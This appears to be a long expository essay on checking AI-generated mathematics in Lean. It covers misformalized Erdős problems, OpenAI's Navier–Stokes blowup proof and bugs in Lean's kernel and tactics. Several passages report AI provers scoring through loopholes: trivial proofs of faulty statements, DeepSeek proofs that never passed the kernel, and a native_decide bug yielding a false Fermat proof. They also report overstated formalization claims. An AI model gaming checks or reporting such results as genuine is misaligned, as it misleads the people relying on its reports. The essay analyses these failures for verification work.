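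The answer depends heavily on whether 1, the zeroth power of every base, is available. If it is, there is a short proof. List all the powers of all the bases in increasing order, which for 3, 4 and 7 gives 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49 and so on. Let x be the next number to be listed. For a base d whose next unused power is dᵐ, its powers already listed add up to (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1) because x is the smallest unused power. Adding over all the bases gives at least x − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. So each number in the list is at most 1 more than the sum of everything before it. Adding the numbers one at a time then shows that the sums include every positive integer.

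Without 1, the list starts 3, 4, 7 and the argument fails immediately. The bases must now also have no common factor. If they were all even, for instance, every sum would be even. Stefan Burr, Erdős, Ronald Graham and Wen-Ching Winnie Li posed this harder version in 1996. Aristotle proved the version that includes 1, which Erdős posed in two 1997 problem collections.

In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a discussion on the Lean community's chat server, Nguyễn (2025) asked whether the result was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the Erdős problems should first confirm that the Lean statement was right. Bloom did so within hours. He judged it a correct proof of a question Erdős had asked in at least one source, but said this was the easier of the two questions, at about the level of a competition problem. He speculated that Erdős might have been thinking of the harder question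 in 1997 and miswritten it. The 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy solution, which suggests that it was overlooked.

According to *Formal Conjectures*, the Lean statement had its own error, an unintended extra hypothesis. This weakened the theorem, so a proof that relied on the hypothesis could have failed to settle even the easier question. Aristotle's proof never used it and therefore still works without it. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* now gives the two versions as separate theorems and credits the solution with proving the easier one.

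### Problem 728: a source that allowed trivial answers

Unlike the versions of problem 124, the published wording of problem 728 was not a reasonable question. It concerns whole numbers a, b and n for which a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, with a and b larger than εn, where ε is a positive constant. The question is whether a + b − n can be larger than any chosen multiple of log n.

For ε below 1, setting a = b = n answers this. Then a + b − n = n, so both products equal n!·n! and each divides the other. The condition holds for large n because n grows faster than any multiple of log n. The source also needed an upper limit to keep a + b − n of the same order as log n. DeepMind's researchers count this as the one mathematical error in the table above.

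*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) recounts that on 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof, obtained by giving Aristotle an informal argument from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. The proof settled one reading of the problem, but participants in the website's forum could not tell whether Erdős had intended that reading. They discussed what he must have meant and classed the proof as a partial result. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the reading they had agreed on, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a formal proof of that version.

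The new theorem is that, for any positive constants C₁ < C₂ and any ε between 0 and 1/2, infinitely many triples satisfy the divisibility condition with a + b − n between C₁ log n and C₂ log n, and with a and b between εn and (1 − ε)n. The upper limit on a and b excludes the trivial answer. The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, which reduces the condition to one binomial coefficient dividing another. The exponent of a prime p in the larger coefficient equals the number of carries when one adds m to itself in base p. A counting argument shows that some m produces enough carries for every prime at once.

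The kernel's result was the same on 4 January and 6 January, and only the forum discussion distinguished a partial result from a solution. The mathematician Terence Tao described the problem as solved in its spirit, as the website's community had reconstructed it. He also said the faulty wording was part of the reason no one had explicitly addressed the problem before. Carl Pomerance, an expert on divisibility questions of this kind, soon showed that methods from one of his older papers were enough to solve it. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728* includes the upper limit in its Lean statement and notes that the website was still displaying the trivial version.

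### Problem 978: a condition that stopped working

A number is *squarefree* if no square larger than 1 divides it, cube-free if no cube larger than 1 divides it, and so on for higher powers. For example, 12 is cube-free but not squarefree. Problem 978 concerns a polynomial f of degree k with integer coefficients that does not factor. Primereboot's *Problem #978*, a copy of the website's entry from early 2026, requires k to be larger than 2 and not a power of 2, and the leading coefficient to be positive. The entry's two questions are whether f(n) is free of (k − 1)-th powers for a positive proportion of all n, and whether f(n) is free of (k − 2)-th powers for infinitely many n.

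The answer to the question about (k − 2)-th powers is no for every cubic polynomial (k = 3). Every integer is a first power, so f(n) could have no divisor above 1 and would have to be 1 or −1. A cubic polynomial takes each of these values at most three times. A Lean statement includes this case, which a person reading the question would skip.

Higher degrees have a subtler problem. Consider this polynomial of degree 5:

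f(n) = n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)(n + 4) + 8

The product of five consecutive integers is divisible by 120, and therefore by 8, so f(n) is divisible by 8 = 2³ for every n and is never cube-free. The polynomial does not factor, because it does not factor modulo 3. Its degree is not a power of 2, and its leading coefficient is 1. It therefore meets every condition in the website's wording, and the answer for k = 5 is no.

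The wording probably went wrong because someone carried a condition over from one question to the other. *Arithmetical Properties of Polynomials* (Erdös, 1953) states in its opening sentence that its polynomials have coefficients with no common factor. Any number that divides every value of such a polynomial must also divide k!. But 2ᵏ⁻¹ divides k! only when k is a power of 2, as with k = 4, where 8 divides 24. Excluding values of k that are powers of 2 therefore removes every polynomial whose values all share a (k − 1)-th power, but not every polynomial whose values all share a (k − 2)-th power, since 2³ divides 5!.

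Repeated attempts to formalize the problem revealed the missing conditions, and the website changed its wording. The new question requires that k be larger than 3 and that, for every prime p, some value f(n) not be divisible by pᵏ⁻². The Lean version took longer to correct. In May 2026, the statement on Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 978* had the new condition with pᵏ⁻¹ in place of pᵏ⁻². That condition excludes nothing, because excluding powers of 2 already guarantees it. The revised statement was still false, since the degree-5 polynomial satisfies the condition: f(0) = 8 is not divisible by 16.

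The original entry also gave n⁴ + 2 as a special case and asked whether it is squarefree infinitely often. But the general question excludes this polynomial because its degree, 4, is a power of 2. The library states the n⁴ + 2 question separately.

### The repair loop

People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution to the library. Mathlib maintainers and other outside experts also audited the initial problems before the first release in May 2025. AI tools now write most new submissions, and reviewers use language models to compare each Lean statement with its source.

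Contributors who introduce a definition should also supply *test lemmas*, which are small theorems that are obviously true if the definition is right. A test lemma stating that x + 1 has only odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty polynomial definition, because nobody could have proved it. The library has 2,144 test statements, 98% of which are proved in the library itself. Another 608 statements develop general facts about new definitions, and the two groups together make up 36% of the collection. Definitions that Mathlib lacks are kept in a separate folder of 251 files. This practice goes back to the Liquid Tensor Experiment, an earlier Lean project to check a theorem of Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze.

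Test lemmas catch errors in definitions but not in the conjectures built from them. A statement can use correct definitions and still have its quantifiers in the wrong order. DeepMind relies on provers to find these errors. AlphaProof regularly attempts to prove and to disprove every statement in the library, and a person inspects each success. Most successes expose a misformalization. Someone then corrects the statement, and the provers try again. Sometimes the correction is also passed back to the source, as it was with problem 978.

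Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran a stronger system, AlphaProof Nexus, on all 353 Erdős statements then in the library. It resolved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences and exposed several misformalizations. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, later examined the nine results. The results belong to seven problems, four of which were unambiguously solved. The answer to problem 741 depends on the definition of "density", a measure of how large a share of the whole numbers a set contains. The system disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, and the question remained open under a third.

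Problems that ask for a value have another loophole besides uninformative answers. Suppose a file contains the equation 1 / 2 * 2 = `sorry` and a solver must replace `sorry` with the answer. Lean accepts the natural number 0, because it then interprets the whole equation over the natural numbers, where 1 / 2 is 0. It also accepts the rational number 1. The library therefore declares the answer in a separate definition with a fixed type, so that the answer cannot change the meaning of the question.

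Checked statements are useful when someone announces a major result. In 2026, formal proofs confirmed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra and a solution of the Hopf problem in geometry, and both used statements already in the library. OpenAI also took its Lean statement for the Navier–Stokes equations from the library. Because other people had written and published these statements before the proofs existed, nobody could have adjusted them to suit the proofs.

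### An audit of 100 statements

To compare AI provers, DeepMind's researchers drew a random sample of 100 statements from the library, excluding open conjectures. Fifty were solved research problems, 43 were test lemmas and other facts about definitions, and seven were textbook results. After releasing the sample, they audited all 100 statements and found 14 unfaithful ones, a number they describe as a lower bound. Seven of the 14 differed slightly in meaning but were still valid problems at least as hard as the intended ones. Four could not be proved as written, so no prover could score above 96%. The other three were weaker than the intended claims.

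Three weakened statements out of 100 have little effect on a score. The best system in the comparison, Claude Opus 5 with Lean tools, proved 68. The researchers conclude that the errors had minimal impact on the results, which is right for this sample. But nearly half of the sample consists of test lemmas and similar facts. Most of these have proofs in the library, so the people who formalized them had already received feedback that is missing for open conjectures. The error rate among open conjectures, which the audit did not measure, could well be higher.

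A few weakened statements also matter far more when provers solve few of the faithful ones. Suppose a library has 1,000 open statements, of which 30 are weakened, in line with the 3% in the audit. If a prover solves half of the weakened statements and 1% of the 970 faithful ones, it reports 15 solutions to weakened statements and about 10 to faithful ones. About 61% of its solutions then settle the wrong statement, although 97% of the library is faithful. If a better prover solves 10% of the faithful statements and the same 15 weakened ones, the share falls to about 13%.

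In this example, the repair loop also lowers the share of wrong solutions. If people correct the 15 weakened statements and run the original prover again, and its chances on the rest are unchanged, it proves 7 or 8 of the other 15 weakened statements and another 10 faithful ones. The share of wrong solutions falls to about 44%, and to about 28% after a third run. In practice progress would be slower, because a prover that has failed on a statement once is likely to fail on it again.

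Harmonic reported on its news page in late 2025 that Aristotle had solved multiple open Erdős problems. The mathematical physicist John Baez identified three of them. For one, problem 480, Aristotle had found a trivial proof that relied on an error in the formal statement.

### Expert review in FrontierMath Erdős

The research institute Epoch AI tried to remove this risk by having an expert choose the problems and read the statements. Its benchmark, which Adamczewski and Bloom designed, consists of 68 Lean conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom selected them for interest and difficulty from the 652 open problems on his website, and included only problems whose solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Fifty of the statements come from Formal Conjectures. If the library had several versions of a problem, Bloom picked the one that best represented it. An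 AI system translated the other 18 statements, and Bloom checked each translation against the original question.

Where Erdős's question was ambiguous, Bloom chose the reading he thought best captured its spirit, usually the hardest one. Some questions also had to change form, because a system in this benchmark has to prove or disprove a claim. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem is to find the smallest number of colors needed to paint the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same color. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, so the problem became three conjectures, one for each number. Each proof must then pass Comparator.

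Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with a budget of $300 per attempt. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra resolved five. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17, many of them in a single release by OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

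GPT-6 Astra's result on Problem 74 shows how a person can tell a real solution from an exploited error. The problem concerns graphs that are nearly *bipartite*, meaning nearly colorable with two colors. Suppose that every n-vertex piece of a graph can be made bipartite by deleting at most f(n) edges, where f(n) grows to infinity very slowly. Erdős, Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi suspected that such a graph could still need infinitely many colors, however slowly f grows. GPT-6 Astra disproved this in all six of its attempts, using three different arguments. Such easy success on a hard problem would normally cast doubt on the statement. However, Bloom read the proof and extracted the theorem that three colors always suffice if f grows slowly enough. This answers the question the three mathematicians asked, and it does not depend on an edge case such as an empty graph.

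The failed attempts are also evidence about the statements. GPT-6 Astra made 172 attempts on 56 of the conjectures it never resolved, two to five on each. A vacuous statement, or one with a counterexample at n = 1, would almost certainly have been resolved. A weakened statement that is still hard could have remained unresolved, and the only check for those so far is Bloom's reading.

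## OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

One statement in the Formal Conjectures library concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers and weather forecasters use to calculate how fluids such as air and water move. The question is whether, according to the equations, a fluid that starts with a smooth flow can become infinitely fast within a finite time. Real fluids can't, so at that moment the equations would no longer describe them. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that the equations have solutions in a generalized sense, but nobody knew whether those solutions stay smooth. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) describes the problems as some of the hardest mathematicians faced at the time.

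### The four official alternatives

For a fluid of constant density, the equations are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f  and  ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point and time, and the left side of the equation for u is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The terms on the right are the forces on the parcel, where ν is the viscosity (internal friction), p is the pressure, and f is an external force such as gravity or stirring. The equation ∇ · u = 0 means the fluid cannot be compressed. The difficult term is (u · ∇)u, because it grows with the square of the velocity, while the viscous term, which smooths the flow, grows only in proportion to the velocity. A flow *blows up* if its speed grows without limit as time approaches some finite moment.

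The mathematician Charles Fefferman wrote the official problem. It lists four alternatives, and a proof of any one of them solves it.

| Alternative | Where the fluid is | External force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) | all of space | none | every smooth start leads to a flow that stays smooth forever |
| (B) | a box that repeats in every direction | none | the same |
| (C) | all of space | any smooth force | for some smooth start and some force, no smooth flow with bounded energy lasts forever |
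| (D) | a box that repeats in every direction | any smooth force | the same as (C), for flows that repeat |

(A) and (C) could both be true, because (A) sets the force to zero while (C) allows a smooth force. Zero counts as a smooth force, so a counterexample to (A) would prove (C), but a blowup that needs a nonzero force would leave (A) open.

### A vortex that starts from rest

OpenAI released a proof of (C) and (D) on 8 September 2026. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits the proof to a system of about 10,000 cooperating agents, running on an unreleased model, that took about 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalize the proof and check it in Lean. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

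The written version, OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, is more than 160 pages long. Its main theorem is that for every viscosity there are a smooth force and a flow that starts at rest and whose speed grows without bound as t approaches 1. The flow stays within a bounded region and its energy stays bounded. The force acts only in a bounded region and for a limited time.

Any incompressible flow solves the equations if you define the force f as whatever remains after you substitute the flow into them. This makes it easy to construct a trivial blowup. For example, a fixed smooth swirl multiplied by t/(1 − t) starts at rest and becomes infinitely fast at t = 1, but only because the force also becomes infinite. The official problem excludes this by requiring the force to be smooth at all times, including t = 1. The difficulty is finding a flow whose speed grows without limit while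 the force and all its derivatives stay finite.

OpenAI's flow is a thin vortex in which fluid spirals inward and leaves along the axis. Moving inward makes the fluid spin faster, just as a skater spins faster when she pulls in her arms. When the time left before t = 1 shrinks by a factor of 100, the core becomes 10 times thinner and the fluid in it moves slightly more than 10 times faster. The core's energy still drops by almost a factor of 10 because its volume shrinks so much.

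The vortex alone would need an infinite force in the ring-shaped zone where its core meets the calmer fluid outside. OpenAI's system filled this zone with rapidly oscillating pulses. Each pulse's velocity averages to zero around the ring, but the pulse still transports momentum on average. Fluid that moves outward while spinning faster than average carries angular momentum outward, and fluid that moves inward while spinning slower has the same effect. The system arranged the pulses so that this transport replaces the infinite part of the force. A tiny external force starts each pulse, the shear of the vortex amplifies it, and viscosity eventually damps it.

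Getting from this flow to (C) takes one more step, because (C) is a claim about every possible solution. The proof has to show that no other smooth flow with the same force, the same start and bounded energy could continue past t = 1. The energy bound is needed because without it, even a fluid at rest with no external force could start moving everywhere at once, driven by a pressure that falls steadily across all of space, and still satisfy the equations.

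### Does the Lean statement match the official problem?

The developers of Formal Conjectures report that OpenAI made only technical changes to the Lean statement it took from the library. According to *Formalization of the Galerkin Construction for the Two-Dimensional Navier-Stokes Equations in Lean* (2026), OpenAI's files cover forced breakdown in all of space and in the repeating box, and an unforced blowup for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. OpenAI also published instructions for checking the results with Comparator.

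A reader still has to compare the statement with Fefferman's text, which is manageable because the statement uses concepts from ordinary calculus. The condition on the force needs the most care. If a Lean version required the force to be smooth only before t = 1, the worthless swirl above would be enough to prove it.

An earlier Lean project shows that such errors happen with this problem. Its final statement was that a smooth solution either exists or breaks down. In March 2025 a Lean developer objected that this statement referred to one given set of starting data. If breakdown only means that no smooth solution exists, the statement is true by logic alone. In January 2026 Freeman (2026), in *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes*, asked the Lean community about an announced Lean proof that flows always stay smooth. No Lean file had appeared, and a Lean user there called the earlier project's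 statement wrong.

The mathematicians who criticized OpenAI's result in September objected to the choice of (C) as the question and to the written proof, but they did not dispute the match with (C).

### Does the official problem match what mathematicians wanted to know?

Most experts write the equations without the force f. According to Scientific American, they had assumed that a blowup would be the same with or without it. Tao (2014) formulates the regularity problem as alternative (A). *Localisation and compactness properties of the Navier–Stokes global regularity problem* (Tao, 2013) compares versions with and without a force and shows, among other implications, that good behavior with a force implies good behavior in general. A blowup with a force does not imply that flows without one blow up.

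*Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett, Scientific American, 21 September 2026) collected reactions to the proof. Luis Silvestre, of the University of Chicago, considered the Clay problem settled but said "the most important problem is unsolved". Diego Córdoba defended the use of a force, arguing that every known fluid is subject to one. He and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the method of building a force that triggers a blowup. The mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster used that method, with AI, to produce a forced blowup for the Euler equations. Tao (2026) described their result in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term* the day before OpenAI's release. Martínez-Zoroa agreed that most other groups were studying the case without a force.

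Córdoba's argument is weaker than it sounds, because gravity cannot produce this blowup. *Density of Forces Producing Navier-Stokes Blowup* (2026) explains that gravity is a *conservative* force, the gradient of a potential, and such a force does no net work on an incompressible fluid in a closed container. A fluid that starts at rest therefore gains no kinetic energy and stays at rest, so OpenAI's force must be non-conservative. The paper also constructs other blowup forces arbitrarily close to a given one, so OpenAI's is not isolated. But these forces, like OpenAI's, are defined as whatever remains when a chosen flow is substituted into the equations.

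Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) soon proved, in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, that a blow-up like OpenAI's depends on the force applied to the fluid. They consider flows that share two features with OpenAI's. The velocity, averaged around the axis, obeys certain limits on its growth, and the flow is exactly symmetric about the axis within some core, however small. Such a flow does not blow up if the force and its first two derivatives stay bounded and the force is *analytic* in space, which means that a convergent power series describes it near each point. This includes flows with no force, since zero is analytic.

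The argument starts from a classical theorem that an analytic force makes the velocity analytic at every moment before the supposed blowup. Two analytic functions that agree in a small ball agree everywhere. A copy of the flow rotated about the axis agrees with the original in the symmetric core, so the two agree everywhere and the whole flow is symmetric. OpenAI's pulses are not symmetric, so they would have to vanish. Constantin and colleagues then show, in the longest part of the paper, that a fully symmetric flow within those growth limits stays finite.

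The theorem covers only flows with both features, so it doesn't apply to a flow whose core is only nearly symmetric. It therefore doesn't establish Howlett's conclusion that OpenAI's method can never work without a contrived force and that the result will never answer the question mathematicians care about. A force can also be physical without being analytic, since no force that vanishes outside a bounded region is analytic. OpenAI's force is contrived because its system computed the force backwards from the intended flow.

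There is still a good case for counting the prize problem as solved. Fefferman deliberately wrote the force into (C) and (D), and the text had been public for 26 years, but experts had wrongly assumed that the force made no difference. In Erdős problem 728, by contrast, the published wording allowed an answer that its author could not have wanted. Quanta Magazine reported the Navier–Stokes problem as resolved, subject to further scrutiny, and Silvestre agreed that it was settled.

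### Blowup without a force

In September it seemed possible that the Navier–Stokes equations blow up only under a force, but that changed on 20 November, when Tao (2026) reported new results in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. He listed them in order of how well mathematicians had digested them. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had written a readable proof, with a Lean formalization, that the Euler equations blow up without a force. The next result was an unforced Navier–Stokes singularity, which Alpöge and Buckmaster found, again with heavy use of AI.

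Silvestre had called this problem unsolved, and the new result shows that a fluid can blow up without an external force. If the fluid fills all of space, the result disproves (A) and proves (C) again with zero force, so the objection to OpenAI's loophole no longer affects the status of the prize problem. If the flow repeats in a box, the same holds for (B) and (D). The theorem of Constantin and colleagues implies that the new flow lacks at least one of the two features they assumed.

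### Does the Lean proof follow the written proof?

The Lean statement and the kernel's acceptance of the Lean proof are enough to know that (C) is true, but people need the written proof to understand why. On 3 September, five days before the release, Tao argued that the regularity problem matters little for practical computations and is valuable for the ideas a solution might bring. He feared that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

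Many readers took the Lean check to cover both the theorem and the 160-page written proof. Scientific American reported on the day of the release that the certification "all but guarantees" the correctness of the proof, which is fair for the theorem but not for the written proof. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) is mainly about this gap. An AI system formalizing a proof starts with a Lean statement and a written argument, and it revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this process rewards it for following the written argument. If that argument is wrong, the system has to abandon it to produce a proof that Lean accepts.

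They start with a school-level example, the claim that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. This is true because p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof based on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where p is 1, and asked it to write this argument in Lean. The model instead found the right factorization and returned a valid Lean proof. Lean's acceptance shows that the claim is true, but a reader who sees the written proof beside a successful check could easily believe that the written proof is correct too.

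The proof in a second example is correct. For a symmetric matrix A, the diagonal entries of A² add up to at least zero. The written proof first changes coordinates to make A diagonal. The model's Lean proof skips that step and uses the symmetry of A to write the total as a sum of squares.

The same thing happened in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes files. Lemma 8.6 of the written proof concerns smooth functions on a square whose opposite edges are joined. Given such a function F with average zero, it finds a function φ whose derivative in the direction (√2 − 1, 1) is F. To bound the first m derivatives of φ, the written lemma requires bounds on the first m + 4 derivatives of F, while the matching Lean theorem requires bounds on the first m + 5.

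The difference comes from how each proof adds up an infinite series. F is a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂), and dividing each wave by a constant times (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂ gives φ. The divisor can be as small as a multiple of 1/|k|, so the division can enlarge a wave by a factor of about |k|. Taking m derivatives enlarges it by up to |k|ᵐ. If m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, its waves are no larger than a multiple of 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴, which leaves terms of size 1/|k|³. About n pairs k have length near n, so the series behaves like the sum of 1/n², which is finite. The Lean proof uses a helper theorem that needs terms of size 1/|k|⁴, so it requires one more bounded derivative of F.

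The estimate on paper is correct, but OpenAI's Lean theorem proves only a weaker one. The weaker estimate does not affect the main result, because F has derivatives of every order.

The other discrepancy is in the step that rules out a second solution. Let w be the difference between the velocities of two supposed solutions. To prove that w is zero, one tracks the energy of w inside a ball of radius R and shows that the pressure moves almost none of it across the boundary when R is large. In the written proof, the bound on this pressure flux depends on B_R, which measures the size of w in the ball. The Lean bound also contains A_R, which measures how steeply w varies there. Bastounis and colleagues point out that the written bound does not follow from the Lean one.

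The arguments behind the bounds also differ. The pressure depends on the velocities through operators called Riesz transforms. The written proof cites a textbook theorem about them in a norm where their behavior is hard to establish. The Lean proof uses only the norm based on squares, where the same fact follows quickly from Fourier analysis, but the resulting bound includes A_R. This was probably easier for the AI system to formalize than the textbook theorem. The Lean bound is still sufficient because viscosity adds a term proportional to A_R² to the energy balance. That term absorbs A_R, and the remainder shrinks to zero as R grows.

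When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about the relevant passages, it found each of the two discrepancies in a little over three minutes. Checking by hand took them much longer. They expect to find substantial mismatches in OpenAI's Euler proof too, but have not examined it in detail. They accept that the Lean code establishes the Navier–Stokes theorem. They do not claim that the written Navier–Stokes proof is wrong, and neither discrepancy is evidence that it is. They rightly conclude that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other.

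The distinction matters in practice because people build on the details of a proof. Constantin and colleagues took the growth limits and the symmetric core from the written text, cited where each is stated, and added that they had not verified the construction. The theorem that a blowup exists doesn't mention a symmetric core. Their own theorem about flows with these features does not depend on the construction, but applying it to OpenAI's flow relies on pages that the Lean check does not cover, unless the Lean lemmas also establish these properties.

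So far, the remedy has been manual work. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* and its companion *Part II*, rewrote OpenAI's argument for human readers. They claim no original mathematics, although they introduced a simpler model of the inner core to explain that part. Another approach is to publish the differences. *Quantitative global regularity for Navier-Stokes equations with odd viscosity* (2026), which also comes with a Lean formalization, lists the points where the formal and written proofs differ. Its three theorems are checked in Lean, but not every intermediate estimate or constant is. The authors corrected the text wherever formalizing it exposed a mistake.

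### Can any program translate faithfully every time?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no translator can be perfect. Suppose an author picks a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients and defines N as the smallest natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The identity holds for every number r, but N doesn't exist for some polynomials. For example, x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 always has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so N doesn't exist and r is undefined. A Lean translation can hide this, because Mathlib's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 for the empty set. N then becomes 0, r becomes 1, and Lean accepts the identity. Bastounis and colleagues hold that a faithful translator must refuse such a text, so it must be able to tell whether N exists.

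No program can do this for every polynomial. The *halting problem* is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop, and Alan Turing proved that no program can solve it in all cases. Later mathematicians showed how to turn any program into a polynomial equation that has a solution exactly when the program stops, and nine unknowns are enough. With the right polynomial, "N exists" means "this program runs forever on at least one input". Even a machine that could answer every halting question could not always decide that, since it might have to ask about infinitely many inputs. Bastounis and colleagues produce questions at any level of difficulty by adding further layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition of N. They conclude that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem, meaning any problem that a fixed number of such layers can express.

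The theorem is correct, but it concerns a translator that never fails on any text, including texts designed to defeat it, and gives no error rate for ordinary texts. Theorem proving is undecidable in general, yet AI provers still prove many theorems. Authors also usually show that a number exists before they name it, so the translator can tell from the text that it exists.

It is also doubtful that a translator has to settle whether N exists. Here B n means that the equation has no solution for that n:

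```lean
theorem identity (N : ℕ) (hN : IsLeast {n | B n} N)
    (r : ℚ) (hr : r = 1 / (N + 1)) :
    (r + 1) ^ 2 = r ^ 2 + 2 * r + 1 := by ring
```

This version assumes that N is the smallest such number instead of having Lean supply one. The translator can add the author's unstated claim, `∃ n, B n`, as a separate statement with `sorry` for its proof. Together, the two statements express everything the author asserted, including any mistake, and the translator can write them without knowing whether N exists. Bastounis and colleagues would object that the theorem is vacuous if N doesn't exist, but in that case the second statement is false, and anyone who tries to prove it can discover the error. The hard part is checking the author's claim, and a human translator would face the same difficulty.

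The errors that people find are more mundane. In the spring of 2026 Meta announced that its AI had formalized 26 mathematics textbooks, with 45,000 Lean declarations in about 500,000 lines. Other AI systems did most of the checking for faithfulness. Lean users then read some of the files, and Bastounis and colleagues quote their verdicts. Meta had reported 56% of the target statements in one book as formalized, but Jack McCarthy could not find any accurate ones. Brian Nugent found that the results the system had proved in the algebraic geometry folder were the ones already in Mathlib.

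## Errors in the proof checker itself

In every case so far, the kernel's result was correct for the formal statement, and the error was in the statement or in how people interpreted the result. But the kernel can also have bugs, as can the other software that affects what Lean reports. In 2026 AI systems became very good at finding errors in both, and Lean's developers spent part of the summer closing off ways to prove false theorems.

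### What a Lean verdict depends on

Lean's kernel includes the rules for types that users define. The official version, written in C++, also relies on a library for arithmetic with very large numbers and on Lean's *runtime*, the code that manages memory while a program runs. A bug in any of these can make the kernel accept an invalid proof.

A verdict also depends on the axioms, and some tactics add their own. Suppose a theorem states that a large number is prime. The tactic `decide` runs a primality test inside Lean's logic, so the kernel can check the calculation, but this is slow. The variant `native_decide` compiles the test into machine code, runs it and adds the answer as an axiom. The kernel doesn't repeat the calculation, so the proof depends on the compiler being correct. Lean also lets programmers attach a fast implementation to a function whose logical definition is slow. `native_decide`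 runs the fast implementation, so the proof also depends on the programmer having made the two agree.

The command `#print axioms` reveals steps that rely on the tactic `native_decide`. According to the Lean Language Reference, these steps all used to appear as one axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`, but since version 4.29.0 each calculation has its own axiom with `_native` in its name. AI provers use the tactic often enough for it to matter. In *Automated verification of native_decide*, a post on the Lean community's chat server, GasStationManager (2025) names Aristotle, Kimina Prover and Claude Opus 4.5, and considers most of their uses benign. As a safeguard, the post proposes asking an AI for a second proof of the same goal without the tactic.

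### A false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a tiny Lean "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Lean 4.33.1 marked with its blue check marks. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that the company found the underlying bug while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new code review method.

The bug was in a function that extracts part of a string. If the part starts far beyond the end of the string, the function's logical definition gives the empty string, but the compiled code returned the entire string. Ordinary evaluation therefore proved that the result was empty, while `native_decide` certified that it contained text. This contradiction could be used to prove any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

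The kernel made no mistake here. It checked a valid deduction from an axiom, and the axiom was false. For this proof, `#print axioms` lists the three standard axioms and a fourth:

```
[propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound, flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1]
```

Anyone who followed Lean's guidance would have stopped at the fourth name, which is an extra axiom. Comparator rejects such a proof unless someone has explicitly permitted that axiom. A reader who looked only at the check marks would have had no warning. Every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 had the bug. A Lean developer proposed a fix for the memory problem about 90 minutes after the report and merged it within about three hours. Another developer took five days to fix the mismatch between the definition and the compiled code.

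### Three DeepSeek proofs that the kernel never checked

An earlier bug let AI provers get credit for proofs that had never passed the kernel. The tactic `apply?` searches the library for a theorem that would finish the current step. While a step is unfinished, Lean keeps an internal placeholder similar to `sorry` and warns the user about it. In versions before 4.20.0, the warning could fail to appear when the placeholder was combined with a mismatch in *universe levels*, the ranks that Lean assigns to types to prevent paradoxes. Lean then reported success even though it had produced no theorem that passed the normal kernel check.

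Ammanamanchi and colleagues found at least three such proofs among those claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a prover that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025. One was for a miniF2F problem, and the other two, from the smaller 7B model, were for problems in PutnamBench, which is drawn from the Putnam competition for university students. A scoring program that checks only for errors and warnings would count all three problems as solved.

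They recommend Comparator to anyone who scores provers but doubt that it covers a bug like this one. The Lean Language Reference suggests that it does. Comparator exports the finished proofs and has the kernel recheck them in a separate step, so it would have nothing to export for a theorem that never reached the kernel.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

A more serious error was in the kernel itself. The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a number if it is even, and otherwise multiplies it by 3 and adds 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture, which has been open for almost a century, is that repeating the procedure from any positive whole number eventually reaches 1.

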